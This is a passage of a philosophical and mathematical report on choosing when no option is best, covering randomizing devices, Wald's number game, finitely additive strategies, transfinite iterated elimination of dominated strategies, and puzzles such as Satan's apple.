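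Yu (2014) points out in *The Creation of a Surpassable World* that we readily forgive Jove's bad luck because his initial standard ensures that even the worst world he might have created is a good one. Yu gives the example of drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. If the brakes fail and a dog dies, we can fairly easily blame bad luck, but this is much harder if five children die. Jove therefore needs a demanding standard, but if there is no strictest one, he has the same problem choosing a standard as he had choosing a world.

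### Better devices

Even if Jove's standard is the strictest possible, he may have used an inferior device. *Can God Choose a World at Random?* (Kraay 2008) describes a procedure that runs any given device and adds one to the result. The new procedure is just as random and always leads to a better world. No device is best, because we can improve any device this way. Kraay concludes that God could defensibly leave the choice to chance only if exactly one device were available, which he finds extremely implausible.

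Kraay extends this conclusion to ties. If several worlds tie for best, God could use any of many equally good devices to select one, but would need a reason or another device to choose which device to use. Lloyd Strickland proposed that God could run all of the devices, if there are finitely many, and repeat this until one world comes out ahead. Kraay replies that Strickland gives no reason to think this procedure better than any other.

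The objection seems too strong for ties. It implies that a shopper may not toss a coin to decide between two identical cans of soup unless they can justify using that coin instead of another. But if the shopper may pick a can without a reason, they may pick a coin the same way. According to the add-one objection, God has a reason against every device, just as the player of the number-naming game has a reason against every number, so that objection doesn't depend on requiring a reason to choose between equal options.

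### Comparing the devices' results

Jove's story doesn't specify how likely each number is, but under ordinary probability theory the numbers can't all have the same chance. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that if we list infinitely many separate outcomes as a first, a second and so on, the chance of getting one of them is the sum of their chances. If each number had a chance of one in a million, the first two million numbers would together have a chance of 2, which is impossible. The same problem arises for any other positive chance. If each number had a chance of 0, the chances would add up to 0 instead of 1.

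A countably additive device must therefore make some numbers more likely than others. One such device counts upwards from 1 and stops at each number with probability p. The chance that it gets past n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Its mean result is the sum of these chances, starting with n = 0, which is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p. A smaller p gives a higher mean and a better chance of passing any given number. But if p is 0, the device never stops, and the player gets nothing.

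| Device | Mean result | Chance of a result above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at each number with probability 1/100 | 100 | about 0.004% |
| Stops at each number with probability 1/1,000 | 1,000 | about 37% |
| Stops at each number with probability 1/10,000 | 10,000 | about 90% |
| Yields 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ | infinite | about 0.2% |
| Yields 2ⁿ + 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ | infinite | about 0.2% |

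If the player ranks options by expected utility, using a device with a finite mean is no better than naming some number. For example, a device with a mean of 100 is worth as much as naming 100, and naming 101 is better than either. Only a device with an infinite mean can be better than every number.

The fourth device in the table has the same payoffs and chances as the St. Petersburg gamble, so its mean is infinite. But it yields 2 half of the time and has only about a one in 550 billion chance of reaching a trillion, so many people would rather name a trillion than use it.

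The fifth device yields 3, 5, 9 and so on where the fourth yields 2, 4, 8 and so on. Both have infinite means, but the fifth dominates the fourth because its result is one higher whatever happens. The player turned to devices because no number was best, but there is no best device either, since we can always add one again to get a better one.

The player must also decide whether to accept the result. If the fourth device yields 8, the player can still name 9 or run the device again. Running it again has a higher expected value than 8 or any other number it might have shown. Kraay raises a similar worry about why God should use the first result rather than the second or third, but doubts that it is decisive. A player who is free to ignore the device remains responsible for the number they name.

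### The game for two players

Randomising can solve problems that no single option solves. In rock, paper, scissors, every move loses to another, but a player who makes each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. *Zero-sum games with charges* (Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva, 2017) traces the general result to John von Neumann, who showed in 1928 that a game has a value if two players each have finitely many moves and one player's gain is the other's loss. The value is an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can prevent the first from exceeding. Both players may need mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to their moves.

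In 1945 Abraham Wald showed that a game with infinitely many moves need not have a value. In one version of his game, two players each name a whole number without knowing the other's. Whoever names the higher number wins one unit from the other, and nobody wins anything if they tie. Unbounded utility can't be the reason this game has no value, since nobody can win or lose more than one unit.

Suppose the first player uses a countably additive mixed strategy. The probabilities of all the numbers add up to 1, so there is some N for which the probabilities of the numbers up to N add up to at least 0.99. The second player can name N + 1 and win with probability at least 0.99. Against the device that stops with probability 1/100, for example, naming 460 is enough. Against the device that yields 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, naming 129 wins with probability 127/128. The infinite mean doesn't help the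 first player, because the size of a winning number doesn't affect the payoff.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing their own strategy alone. If this game had one, each player's expected winnings would be at least 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, because each could expect to win that much by naming a high enough number. But one player's winnings are the other's losses, so the two amounts must add up to zero. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

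The game also has no value. We can replace 0.99 in the proof with any probability below 1, so the first player can't guarantee anything better than losing one unit. Neither can the second player. Capraro and Scarsini (2012), in *Existence of equilibria in countable games*, call this the best-known example of a game with countably many moves and no equilibrium.

### Finitely additive strategies

The opponent can win with probability 0.99 because finitely many numbers account for 99 per cent of the first player's strategy. This need not be so if we allow probabilities that are only finitely additive. With these, the chance of getting a number from any of finitely many sets with no members in common is still the sum of the sets' chances, but this may fail for infinitely many sets. Each number can therefore have a chance of zero even though the chance of getting some number is 1. Bruno de Finetti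 argued for such probabilities. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, quotes his remark that if it is absurd for infinitely many such terms to add up to 1, this is true of infinitesimals and not of zeros.

We can start to build a fair device of this kind by matching chances to proportions. About half the numbers up to any large limit are even, so an even number should have a chance of 1/2. Any single number makes up a shrinking proportion as the limit rises, so it should have a chance of zero. But some sets have no settled proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* gives the example of numbers with an odd number of digits, which make up about 9 per cent of the numbers below a million but about 91 per cent of those below ten million. Mathematicians can extend the proportions to a finitely additive probability for every set of numbers, but they prove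 this using a form of the axiom of choice, which gives no method for building the device.

Such a device would give the player a best option in the game of naming a number below 100. As before, naming n is worth 100 − 100/(n + 1). For any positive margin, the device has zero chance of selecting a number whose payoff falls short of 100 by more than that margin, because there are only finitely many such numbers. Its expected utility is therefore exactly 100, which no countably additive strategy can achieve. But every number it might select is worth less than 100, so a player who sees the result will always prefer to name a higher number.

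A fair device can answer the add-one objection for a player who considers only the chance of each set of numbers. Mathematicians can choose the probabilities so that adding one to the result doesn't change any of these chances, which leaves that player no reason to add one. But adding one still gives a higher number on each run, so the objection remains for a player who compares the two procedures run by run.

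In *Remarks on Jove and Thor*, Gwiazda (2008) argues that Jove surpasses Thor because Jove's device is almost certain to select a number above 888. In Yu's summary, Gwiazda assigns an infinitesimal chance, not zero, to the numbers up to 888. But similar reasoning leads to conflicting comparisons between Jove and Juno. Suppose they use separate fair devices and Jove sees that his has selected 777. Juno is then almost certain to get a higher number, as she would be whatever number Jove had seen. If Juno looks first, Jove is almost certain to do better, so which of them should expect to win depends on whose number is seen first.

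The same reversal occurs in Wald's game if both players use finitely additive strategies that give every number a chance of zero. For each number the first player might name, the second player's number is higher with probability 1, and vice versa. The first player's expected payoff is therefore −1 if we average over the second player's numbers first, and +1 if we average over the first player's numbers first. Fubini's theorem guarantees that the order makes no difference in this game when the strategies are countably additive, but these strategies are not.

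David Heath and William Sudderth showed in 1972 that games like this have a value if we fix the order of averaging. But *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011) notes that the value favours the player whose numbers we average over first, although the rules treat both players alike. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also examine Wald's game in *A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games Involving Finitely Additive Strategies* (2012). Flesch and colleagues report that Schervish and Seidenfeld allow weighted averages of the two payoffs. Equal weights give a fair payoff of 0, but other weights give every other amount between −1 and +1. If we choose equal weights because they are fair, we are assuming that the game should be fair.

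The payoff is unsettled because the two strategies determine the chance that the first player's number belongs to one set and the second player's to another, but not the chance that the second number is higher. Flesch and colleagues consider players who make different assumptions about that chance. Two optimists, who each assume the value most favourable to themselves, would both expect to win for certain. A pessimist, who assumes the least favourable value, can guarantee no higher payoff than with countably additive strategies.

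Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) prove in *All Games Have Equilibria* that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies, however many players and moves it has. But in Wald's game, the equilibrium payoffs include every amount from −1 to +1. Khan and colleagues give special attention to equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite versions of a game, but these limits don't settle what a player of Wald's game should expect. If neither player may name a number above N, both will name N and tie, however large N is. If the second player's limit is always one higher than the first player's, the second player always wins. Wald's game could be treated as the limit of either series of finite games, and its rules don't determine which to use.

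Players would also need a way to carry out a finitely additive strategy. Tossing coins isn't enough, even infinitely many times. If the tosses have countably additive probabilities, any ordinary rule for turning them into a number gives countably additive probabilities too, and the opponent can again name a number that wins at least 99 per cent of the time.

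## Removing the worst option again and again

The natural numbers have no best member, but they have a worst one, so the player of the number-naming game could cross out 0, then 1, which is now the worst number left, then 2, and so on, and take whatever remains at the end. Each deletion looks safe, because nobody should choose an option when every other remaining option is better. On a finite menu without ties, this procedure always ends with the best option. On an infinite menu, some options may remain after infinitely many deletions, so we need a way to number the steps that follow.

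### Ordinals

A set is well-ordered if it has a complete strict ordering in which every non-empty subset has a first member. Ordinals are numbers for the positions in such an ordering. The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all of them and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω + ω, and the series never ends. A successor ordinal comes immediately after another ordinal, as 5 comes after 4 and ω + 1 comes after ω. A limit ordinal, such as ω or ω + ω, comes after infinitely many ordinals but immediately after none of them.

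The members of any well-ordered set can be paired, in order, with the ordinals below exactly one ordinal, called the set's order type. Three options pair with 0, 1 and 2, so their order type is 3. The natural numbers have order type ω. If we add an option T above them all, T takes position ω and the order type becomes ω + 1. Adding an option below them all instead would leave the order type at ω, because each number would move up one position and every position would still be finite.

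The procedure has four rules.

- Start with the whole menu.
- If two or more options remain and one of them is the worst, delete it.
- At a limit step, keep only the options that survived every earlier step.
- If only one option remains, stop and choose it.

A player who spent a minute on each deletion would never reach step ω, but one who spent half a minute on the first, a quarter of a minute on the second, and so on would reach it after one minute. The procedure doesn't have to take place in time, though, because the rules define which options remain at each ordinal. We can therefore ask what the result is even if nobody could carry out the deletions.

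### The procedure on five menus

The table applies the rules to the five sets of options from the beginning of the report.

| Options | What happens | Choice | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers | One number goes at each step, and none is left at step ω | none | none |
| Negative integers | There is no worst option to delete | none | −1 |
| All integers | There is no worst option to delete | none | none |
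| Numbers from 0 up to but excluding 100 | 0 goes, and then there is no worst option | none | none |
| Natural numbers plus T | Only T is left at step ω | T | T |

After n deletions from the natural numbers, n and everything above it remain. The next deletion removes n, so no number is left after all the finite steps. The rule against deleting the only remaining option never applies, because infinitely many numbers remain after each finite step.

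We can't save the procedure by changing the rule for limit steps to restore the options that remained just before the menu became empty, because there is no last step before ω. Restoring every deleted option doesn't help either. In *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, Apt examines a rule that keeps an option from the original menu unless a remaining option beats it. This rule deletes all the natural numbers in one step. No option then remains to beat any number, so the rule restores them all, deletes them all again, and never settles.

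The procedure also has a weakness before any infinite step. Unlike God in Rubio's argument about creation, an ordinary player can still name 0 after rejecting it. A player who deletes 1 as the worst number left therefore needs a further reason to ignore 0. Ignoring rejected options seems harmless when the procedure ends with an option better than all the rest, but if it leaves no options, that does not by itself prove that every choice of number is irrational.

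### When removal ends in a choice

On a non-empty well-ordered menu, the procedure ends in a choice exactly when the order type is a successor ordinal. The choice is then the greatest element.

To prove this, we number the options from the worst upwards as 0, 1 and so on, using every ordinal below the order type. We first show that, unless the procedure has already stopped, the options left at step α are option α and everything above it. This holds at step 0, because the whole menu remains. If it holds at step α, option α is the worst left, and deleting it leaves option α + 1 and everything above. At a limit step λ, every option β below λ is already gone, because it was deleted by step β + 1, which comes before λ. Option λ and everything above it remain.

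Suppose the order type is a successor ordinal, γ + 1. Option γ is then the greatest. At every step α before γ, both option α and option γ remain, so the procedure continues. At step γ, only option γ remains, and the procedure chooses it.

Now suppose that the order type is a limit ordinal. For every α below it, α + 1 is also below it, so at least two options remain at step α. The procedure therefore never reaches a sole survivor, and by the step equal to the order type it has deleted every option. This completes the proof, because the order type of a non-empty menu is greater than 0 and so is either a successor or a limit ordinal.

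The length of the process doesn't determine whether an option remains at the end. If three better options follow the natural numbers, the order type is ω + 3. The first ω steps leave those three, and two more deletions leave the best. If a second copy of the natural numbers follows the first, with all its members better than those of the first, the order type is ω + ω. The procedure then removes the first copy in ω steps and the second in another ω, leaving no options.

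A well-ordered menu has a successor order type exactly when it has a last member, so on these menus elimination makes a choice exactly when there is a best option. On other menus, such as the negative integers, elimination can fail even though there is a best option. But it never makes a choice when there is no best option. If elimination leaves a sole survivor, that survivor was present at every deletion, and each deleted option was worse than everything else then present. The survivor is therefore better than every other option.

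### What the axiom of choice offers

A player who wants an answer for every menu might turn to the axiom of choice, which states that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that selects one member from each. If the sets are all the possible menus, the function selects an option from every menu, including those with no best option. The well-ordering theorem, which is equivalent to the axiom, states that every set can be ordered so that each of its non-empty subsets has a first member. Given such an ordering of all the options, the rule "take the first" selects one from each menu.

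These functions can be unrelated to what the agent prefers. For the natural numbers we don't need the axiom, because their usual order is already a well-ordering. A player who follows the rule "take the first" then names 0.

We could also delete the options in the order given by a well-ordering with a last member, but the option left would depend on which number we put last. In the order 0, 1, …, 6, 8, 9, …, 7, the number 7 comes after all the others, so the order type is ω + 1 and elimination leaves 7. Putting 2 or a trillion last instead would leave that number. For the real numbers from 0 up to but excluding 100, the theorem implies that a well-ordering exists but gives no way to describe one.

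A selection function can obey condition α, so that removing other options never changes its selection, and still select a worse option over a better one. If it selects n when every natural number is available, it must also select n when the only options are n and n + 1, even though n + 1 is the larger prize.

We can avoid this by requiring the function to select the best option whenever there is one, and using the axiom only for the remaining menus. The function then violates condition α. Its selections from the remaining menus are still arbitrary, since many other functions meet the same requirement but select different numbers. The axiom guarantees that such a function exists, but it gives the player no reason to follow any particular one.

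### Undominated sets and stable sets

Majority preferences often leave a group without a best option. Social choice theorists, who study how groups should choose, have therefore proposed rules that select a set of acceptable options instead. Two of these rules give sensible results in some cases where preferences form a cycle, so it is natural to try them on the number-naming game.

The Schwartz set is named after the political scientist Thomas Schwartz. Call a non-empty set of options undominated if no option outside it is better than any option inside it. The Schwartz set contains every member of every smallest undominated set, meaning one with no smaller undominated set inside it. For the stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, an undominated set that contains A must also contain C, which is better than A, and therefore B, which is better than C. The only undominated set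 contains all three stamps, so it is also the Schwartz set. If the dealer added a fourth stamp that she liked less than the others, the Schwartz set would not include it.

On the natural numbers, an undominated set that contains n must contain every larger number. The undominated sets are therefore "0 and above", "1 and above", "2 and above" and so on. None of them is smallest, because removing the lowest member always leaves another undominated set, so the Schwartz set is empty. These are exactly the sets that remain after deleting the lowest number a finite number of times. They are also the sets of acceptable answers that a satisficer gets by setting a threshold at 0, 1, 2 and so on. A player who settles for one of these sets therefore still has to decide where to put the threshold.

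John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced stable sets in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). A set is stable if no member is better than another and every option outside the set is worse than some member. The second condition gives a reason to reject each excluded option.

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, and can't compare A with C or B with D. The set containing A and C is stable, because A is better than B and C is better than D. The set containing B and D is also stable. But the stamp collector's preferences, which form a cycle of three, have no stable set. By the first condition, such a set could contain at most one stamp, and no stamp is better than both of the others.

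The natural numbers have no stable set either. One of any two different numbers is better than the other, so a stable set could have at most one member. It can't be empty, because 0 would then be outside the set and no member would be better than 0. It can't contain only n, because n + 1 is outside the set and no worse than n.

The two rules give different results when an agent can either save the panda or take any sum of money, and can't compare saving the panda with any sum. Saving the panda is an undominated set by itself, so the Schwartz set contains only that option. But no set is stable, because a stable set could contain at most one sum and would leave out larger sums that aren't worse than any of its members. The second condition seems to explain what is wrong with saving the panda by default. For each sum, the agent has a reason to prefer a larger sum, but no reason to prefer saving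 the panda.

When preferences have no cycles and one of any two options is always better than the other, both rules select the best option if there is one and nothing otherwise. The player's preferences in the number-naming game meet both conditions, but no option is best, so neither rule selects anything.

### Removing dominated strategies

Game theorists use a more flexible form of elimination. In a game, each player chooses a strategy, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's strategies. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. If nobody will use a dominated strategy, we can delete it. The players then have fewer strategies to expect from each other, so more strategies may become dominated, and we can delete those in another round.

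Common knowledge of rationality justifies this procedure. Nobody uses a dominated strategy, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This also answers the earlier worry about ignoring deleted options, because a player can ignore strategies that another player won't use.

A dominated strategy doesn't have to be the worst one. If we treat the choice of a negative integer as a one-player game, we can therefore delete every option except −1 in a single round, because −1 is better than each of them.

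According to *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025), Barton Lipman first observed in 1994 that some infinite games need more than ω rounds of removing never-best replies. A never-best reply is a strategy that is not best under any belief the player could hold about the others. Every strictly dominated strategy is a never-best reply, but in infinite games a never-best reply may not be strictly dominated.

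Apt describes a simpler game with the same feature. Each of two players names a natural number or passes. If both name numbers, the first player wins by naming exactly one more than the second, and the second wins by naming the same number as the first. The winner receives the number they named. A player who passes when the other names a number receives as much as the best number they could have named would have earned. A player who names a number when the other passes receives that number. If both pass, neither receives anything.

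Apt assumes that each player expects the other to use a particular strategy. The first player's 0 is then never a best reply, so the first round deletes it. The second player's 0 was a best reply only to the first player's 0, so it is deleted next. The first player's 1 was a best reply only to the second player's 0, so it is deleted after that, and so on. After ω rounds, both players can only pass. But a player who expects the other to pass is in effect playing the number-naming game, where naming 5 would earn 5, naming 6 would earn 6, and no reply is best. Round ω + 1 therefore deletes passing too, if we still compare it with the numbers on the original menu.

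Elimination can continue past round ω even when every player always has a best reply. Apt modifies the game by removing the option to pass and adding a third player whose payoff is always 0. Every player now has a best reply to anything the others might do. The first two players still lose all their numbers after ω rounds, one number at a time. The third player's strategies are removed only in round ω + 1, because the other two players then have no strategies left for the third to expect.

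Elimination can take much longer than this. Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, construct a game that takes uncountably many rounds, too many to list as first, second and so on, even in an endless list. They start with a well-ordering of the numbers from 0 to 1 in which 1 comes last. Two players each name one of these numbers. Naming 1 always earns 1. Any other number earns 2 if it comes later in the ordering than the opponent's, and 0 otherwise.

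The first number in the well-ordering can never come later than the opponent's, so it always earns 0, and naming 1 dominates it. Every other number might earn 2, so no others are eliminated in this round. Once the first number has been eliminated for both players, the next one always earns 0 and is eliminated in the following round. Elimination therefore works through the ordering from the bottom, like the repeated removal of the worst option. Because the ordering has a last member, 1 is left at the end.

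Conditions on the game can limit the number of rounds. Apt reports that ω rounds are enough to remove never-best replies if the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. Arieli (2010) proves in *Rationalizability in continuous games* that if the payoffs are bounded and continuous but the strategy sets need not be compact, the process ends at or before the first uncountable ordinal, and that no smaller bound covers every such game. This result applies to a broad class of strategy sets that includes the number line.

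A related rule that deletes weakly dominated strategies also requires transfinite elimination. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) extends this rule to infinite games in which every play ends after finitely many moves. The procedure can eliminate every strategy, and it takes more than ω rounds in an infinite version of the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to stop.

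### How the order of removal can decide the result

*Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance* (Dufwenberg and Stegeman, 2002) showed that the outcome in infinite games can depend on which strategies we remove first. The simplest example has one player, who names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. The usual rule lets us delete any strategy dominated by one still present at the start of the round, but doesn't require us to delete all such strategies at once.

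Every number in this game is dominated. We can therefore pick any number, such as 1/2, and delete all the others in one round, because each has a better number on the menu when the round begins. Then 1/2 is the only option left, so the process ends. We could instead have kept only 0.001, or deleted every number at once and kept none.

The problem seems to be that we deleted the alternatives to 1/2 together with every strategy that dominated them. In 1990, Itzhak Gilboa, Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel used a stricter rule, under which a strategy can be deleted only if one that dominates it survives the round. But Crescenzi (2025), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, proves that if we allow transfinitely many rounds, the stricter rule has exactly the same possible outcomes as the usual one.

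For example, we can use the stricter rule to keep only 1/2. In the first round, we delete the numbers above 1/2 up to and including 3/4. In the second, we delete those up to 7/8, then those up to 15/16, and so on. Each number we delete is worse than some number that survives the round. After ω rounds, no number above 1/2 is left. In the next round, we delete every number below 1/2, since 1/2 is better and still present.

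The same method can select any answer in the number-naming game. To select 7, for example, we delete 8 because 9 is still there, then 9 because 10 is still there, and so on. After ω steps, only the numbers from 0 to 7 remain, and we delete 0 to 6 because 7 is better, which leaves 7 as the answer. Infinitely many numbers better than 7 remain after any finite number of steps, but none remain after all ω steps. Always deleting the lowest remaining number prevents this, because 7 is then deleted before 8.

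### Comparing options with the original menu

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by letting deleted strategies rule out remaining ones. A strategy may be deleted if any of the player's original strategies dominates it, given what the other players can still do. In the game of naming a number between 0 and 1, 1/2 must then be deleted even when it is the only option left, because 3/4 was better. Every order of deletion ends with no strategies left.

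They prove that the order of deletion never affects the outcome under this rule. Suppose that two ways of carrying out the procedure end with the collections of strategies D and D′. Because the second process has ended, no strategy on the original menu dominates a member of D′ if the other players keep to D′. Everything in D′ is present when the first process starts. Suppose that it is all still present at some step. A strategy that dominated a member of D′ at this step would have to be better whatever the other players did with their remaining strategies, including those in D′. No such strategy exists, so the next round can't delete anything in D′. A limit step keeps whatever survived the earlier steps, so everything in D′ survives the first process and belongs to D. By the same reasoning, everything in D belongs to D′, so the two outcomes are identical.

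This proof would fail under the usual rule, since a strategy can end up safe from removal just because the strategies that dominated it are already gone.

Chen and colleagues also show that the procedure always reaches an outcome if we allow enough rounds, because each round before the end deletes at least one strategy and the ordinals continue beyond the size of any set of strategies. Their proof uses the well-ordering theorem, but *Iterated elimination procedures* shows that the axiom of choice isn't needed to prove that such procedures exist. Using the axiom wouldn't prevent the outcome from being empty.

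For a single player, the revised procedure deletes, in any order, every option that has a better one on the original menu. Only the maximal elements remain. If the agent can save the panda or take any sum of money, the procedure deletes all the sums and keeps the panda. The usual rule could keep the panda and any one of the sums.

In games with several players, comparing options with the original menu can give a useful answer that the usual rule does not. In another example from Chen and colleagues, two players each name a number from 0 to 1. A player who names a number below 1/2 earns that number, so a slightly larger number below 1/2 always dominates it. After deleting all these numbers, we can also delete 1/2, because 1 dominates it. The players can now name only numbers above 1/2, and each earns half of the smaller number named.

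The usual rule deletes nothing more at this stage. Against an opponent who names 0.6, for example, naming 0.6 earns at least as much as naming any other remaining number. But 0.6 can now never earn more than 0.3, whereas the deleted number 0.4 would earn 0.4 for certain. If we also compare the remaining numbers with the deleted ones, we delete every remaining number except 1. The game's only equilibrium is for both players to name 1, which earns each of them 1/2.

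The revised procedure can still leave strategies that aren't best replies to one another. In a third example, each player again names a number from 0 to 1, and elimination leaves both with the numbers from 1/2 to 1. Every remaining pair of numbers earns each player 1, so every pair looks like an equilibrium. But a player facing 0.75 would earn 1.4 by naming 0.4 and 1.45 by naming 0.45, both of which were eliminated. The number 0.6 survives only because it does better than those two against some of the opponent's other strategies. Chen and colleagues prove that such false equilibria can't arise in a game with one player, or when elimination leaves each player with a single strategy.

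### When the two rules agree

Apt compares four versions of elimination, which differ in whether they use the original menu or the current one for comparisons, and in whether they can restore deleted strategies. Comparisons with the original menu are monotonic, meaning that a strategy rejected from a larger collection is never kept from a smaller one. Apt proves that every monotonic rule gives the same outcome regardless of the order of elimination. Comparisons with the current menu are not monotonic, because a strategy may become acceptable once its rivals have been removed.

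Apt illustrates the difference with two firms that set prices above 0 and up to 100. Customers buy 100 − p units from the cheaper firm, where p is its price, or half that amount from each firm if the prices are equal. The firms have no costs. If its rival charges more than 50, a firm's best price is 50. If its rival charges 50 or less, the firm has no best reply, because it should undercut its rival by as little as possible and there is no smallest positive amount.

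Only 50 is ever a best reply, so we can delete every other price in the first round. If we then compare 50 only with the prices that remain, both firms keep it. But a firm that charges 49 when its rival charges 50 earns 49 × 51 = 2,499, instead of the 1,250 it would earn by also charging 50. So if we compare 50 with all the original prices, we delete it too.

The usual method can also reach the empty outcome if we delete fewer prices at first. Suppose the first round removes only the prices above 50. Each firm can now undercut any price its rival might charge, and again has no best reply, so the second round deletes everything. Oddly, a more cautious start leads to more deletions. Apt concludes that only the versions that refer to the original menu give a satisfactory account of what rational players may do.

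The choice between the versions doesn't matter if enough best options exist. Dufwenberg and Stegeman showed that the order of removal can't change the outcome if the strategy sets are compact and each player's payoff is upper semicontinuous in that player's own strategy. These conditions are similar to those that guarantee a best option on an infinite menu. If the payoffs are continuous in everyone's strategies, each player also has at least one strategy left at the end. *On the maximal reduction of games* (Patriche 2013) identifies a class of games with discontinuous payoffs where the order doesn't matter either.

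Crescenzi gives an exact condition for the usual rule and the rule of Chen and colleagues to have the same outcomes. If anything on the original menu dominates a strategy that remains when the usual process ends, then some undominated strategy must dominate it. The condition works because the usual rule never deletes an undominated strategy. The undominated strategy that dominates the remaining one would still be present at the end, and we could use it to remove the remaining one, so the process couldn't have ended. In the game of naming a number between 0 and 1, the condition fails because every number better than 1/2 has a better one above it.

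Crescenzi also shows that we can't trust the usual rule just because the order of removal makes no difference. In one example, two players each name a number. Both may name 1. Otherwise, the first player chooses from 0, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, and the second from 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on. Each receives the smaller of the two numbers, except that both receive 0 if both name 1.

The first player's 0 always earns 0, while 2/3 always earns at least 1/2, so we can delete 0. The second player's 1/2 now earns 1/2, while 3/4 earns at least 2/3, so we delete 1/2 next. Exactly one strategy is dominated at each step, so the order is fixed. After ω rounds, each player has only 1 left, and both earn 0. But if the opponent names 1, every other number on a player's original menu earns at least as much, and every positive one earns more. Elimination therefore leaves each player with a strategy they wouldn't choose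 if they expected the other to use it too.

If we count the deleted numbers, we also delete 1 for both players, and the outcome is empty. Apt says an empty outcome indicates that in some games the players have no rational strategy, and he does not regard it as a defect. Chen and colleagues prove that their procedure keeps exactly the strategies compatible with common knowledge that nobody uses a dominated strategy, so when it keeps none, the players can't have such common knowledge.

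For the number-naming game, this means only that whatever number the player names, a better one was available. Someone who believes in rational dilemmas can take the empty outcome to mean that no answer is permissible. But anyone who thinks a billion is good enough will reject the rule that removed it, since that rule assumes that an option is never permissible if a better one is available.

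## Whether to judge single choices or whole plans

The player of the number-naming game chooses once, but in several well-known puzzles an agent repeatedly decides whether to go on. Each decision to go on looks right, yet an agent who always goes on ends up with nothing, or with something much worse.

### Good steps towards a bad end

Pollock's example of the ever-improving wine comes from a 1983 article in the journal *Noûs*. In the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), Pollock asks when we should drink the wine. An immortal owner who each evening compares drinking it now with drinking it tomorrow will never drink it.

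An owner who had to choose a date in advance would face the number-naming game again, with the nth evening in place of the number n. Nobody would choose "never" in that game, but an owner who thinks only one evening ahead can still reach that outcome without choosing it.

In Edward Gracely's "devil's offer" (1988), a woman in Hell may play a game of chance once for a place in Heaven. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 if she plays tomorrow, 3/4 the day after, and so on. Waiting from day 99 to day 100 improves her chance by only about one in ten thousand, but if an eternity in Heaven is infinitely good, even this small improvement is worth another day in Hell. But if she always waits, she never plays and stays in Hell forever.

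In "Trumped", which Arntzenius and colleagues adapted from a 1997 article by Arntzenius and McCarthy, a man named Donald arrives in Purgatory. God offers him a day in Hell followed by two days in Heaven, after which he will return to Purgatory for good. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of his day in Hell, God offers him two extra days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Donald accepts this deal and every later one for the same reason, and so spends eternity in Hell.

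Such cases can also arise in a finite time. In "Rouble trouble", another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a bank makes infinitely many offers within an hour. Each time, Donald receives ten numbered roubles and must burn the lowest-numbered rouble he has. He gains nine roubles with every offer, but at the end of the hour he has none, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on for every rouble.

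| Case | Result of stopping after n steps | Result of never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ever-improving wine | a wine that has improved n times | no wine |
| Devil's offer | a chance of Heaven close to 1 if n is large | Hell forever |
| Trumped | n days in Hell, then 2n days in Heaven | Hell forever |
| Rouble trouble | 9n roubles | no roubles |

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) call this pattern "discontinuity at infinity" in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. Each choice in a series seems to follow from a plausible principle, but the series approaches a limit whose utility is far below the value that the choices' utilities approach. Utility therefore fails to be upper semicontinuous, as it did when we added "never stop" to the natural numbers.

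Arntzenius and colleagues say Donald's mistake is to consider each offer by itself. A deal that would be favourable alone may not be favourable when combined with the deals he will accept later. For example, if he is going to burn every rouble anyway, the first ten are worth nothing to him. They add that the story of "Trumped" leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God will return with another offer if he refuses one. But an agent who avoids Donald's mistake can still end up badly off.

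### Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay in the Garden and, after that, to eat as much apple as possible.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the story exact utilities. Piece 1 is half of the apple, piece 2 is a quarter, piece 3 is an eighth and so on, and each piece's utility equals its fraction of the apple. Expulsion lowers Eve's utility by 10. The first n pieces have a total utility of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 0.5 for one piece, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten. These totals rise towards 1, but taking every piece has a utility of 1 − 10 = −9.

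Satan asks Eve to consider piece 1. If she takes only finitely many of the others, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway and might as well have piece 1 too. Either way, taking it leaves her half a unit better off. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all.

In this argument, Satan considers every possible combination of Eve's other choices, and taking the piece is better in each. He is also right that no single piece determines whether she takes finitely or infinitely many.

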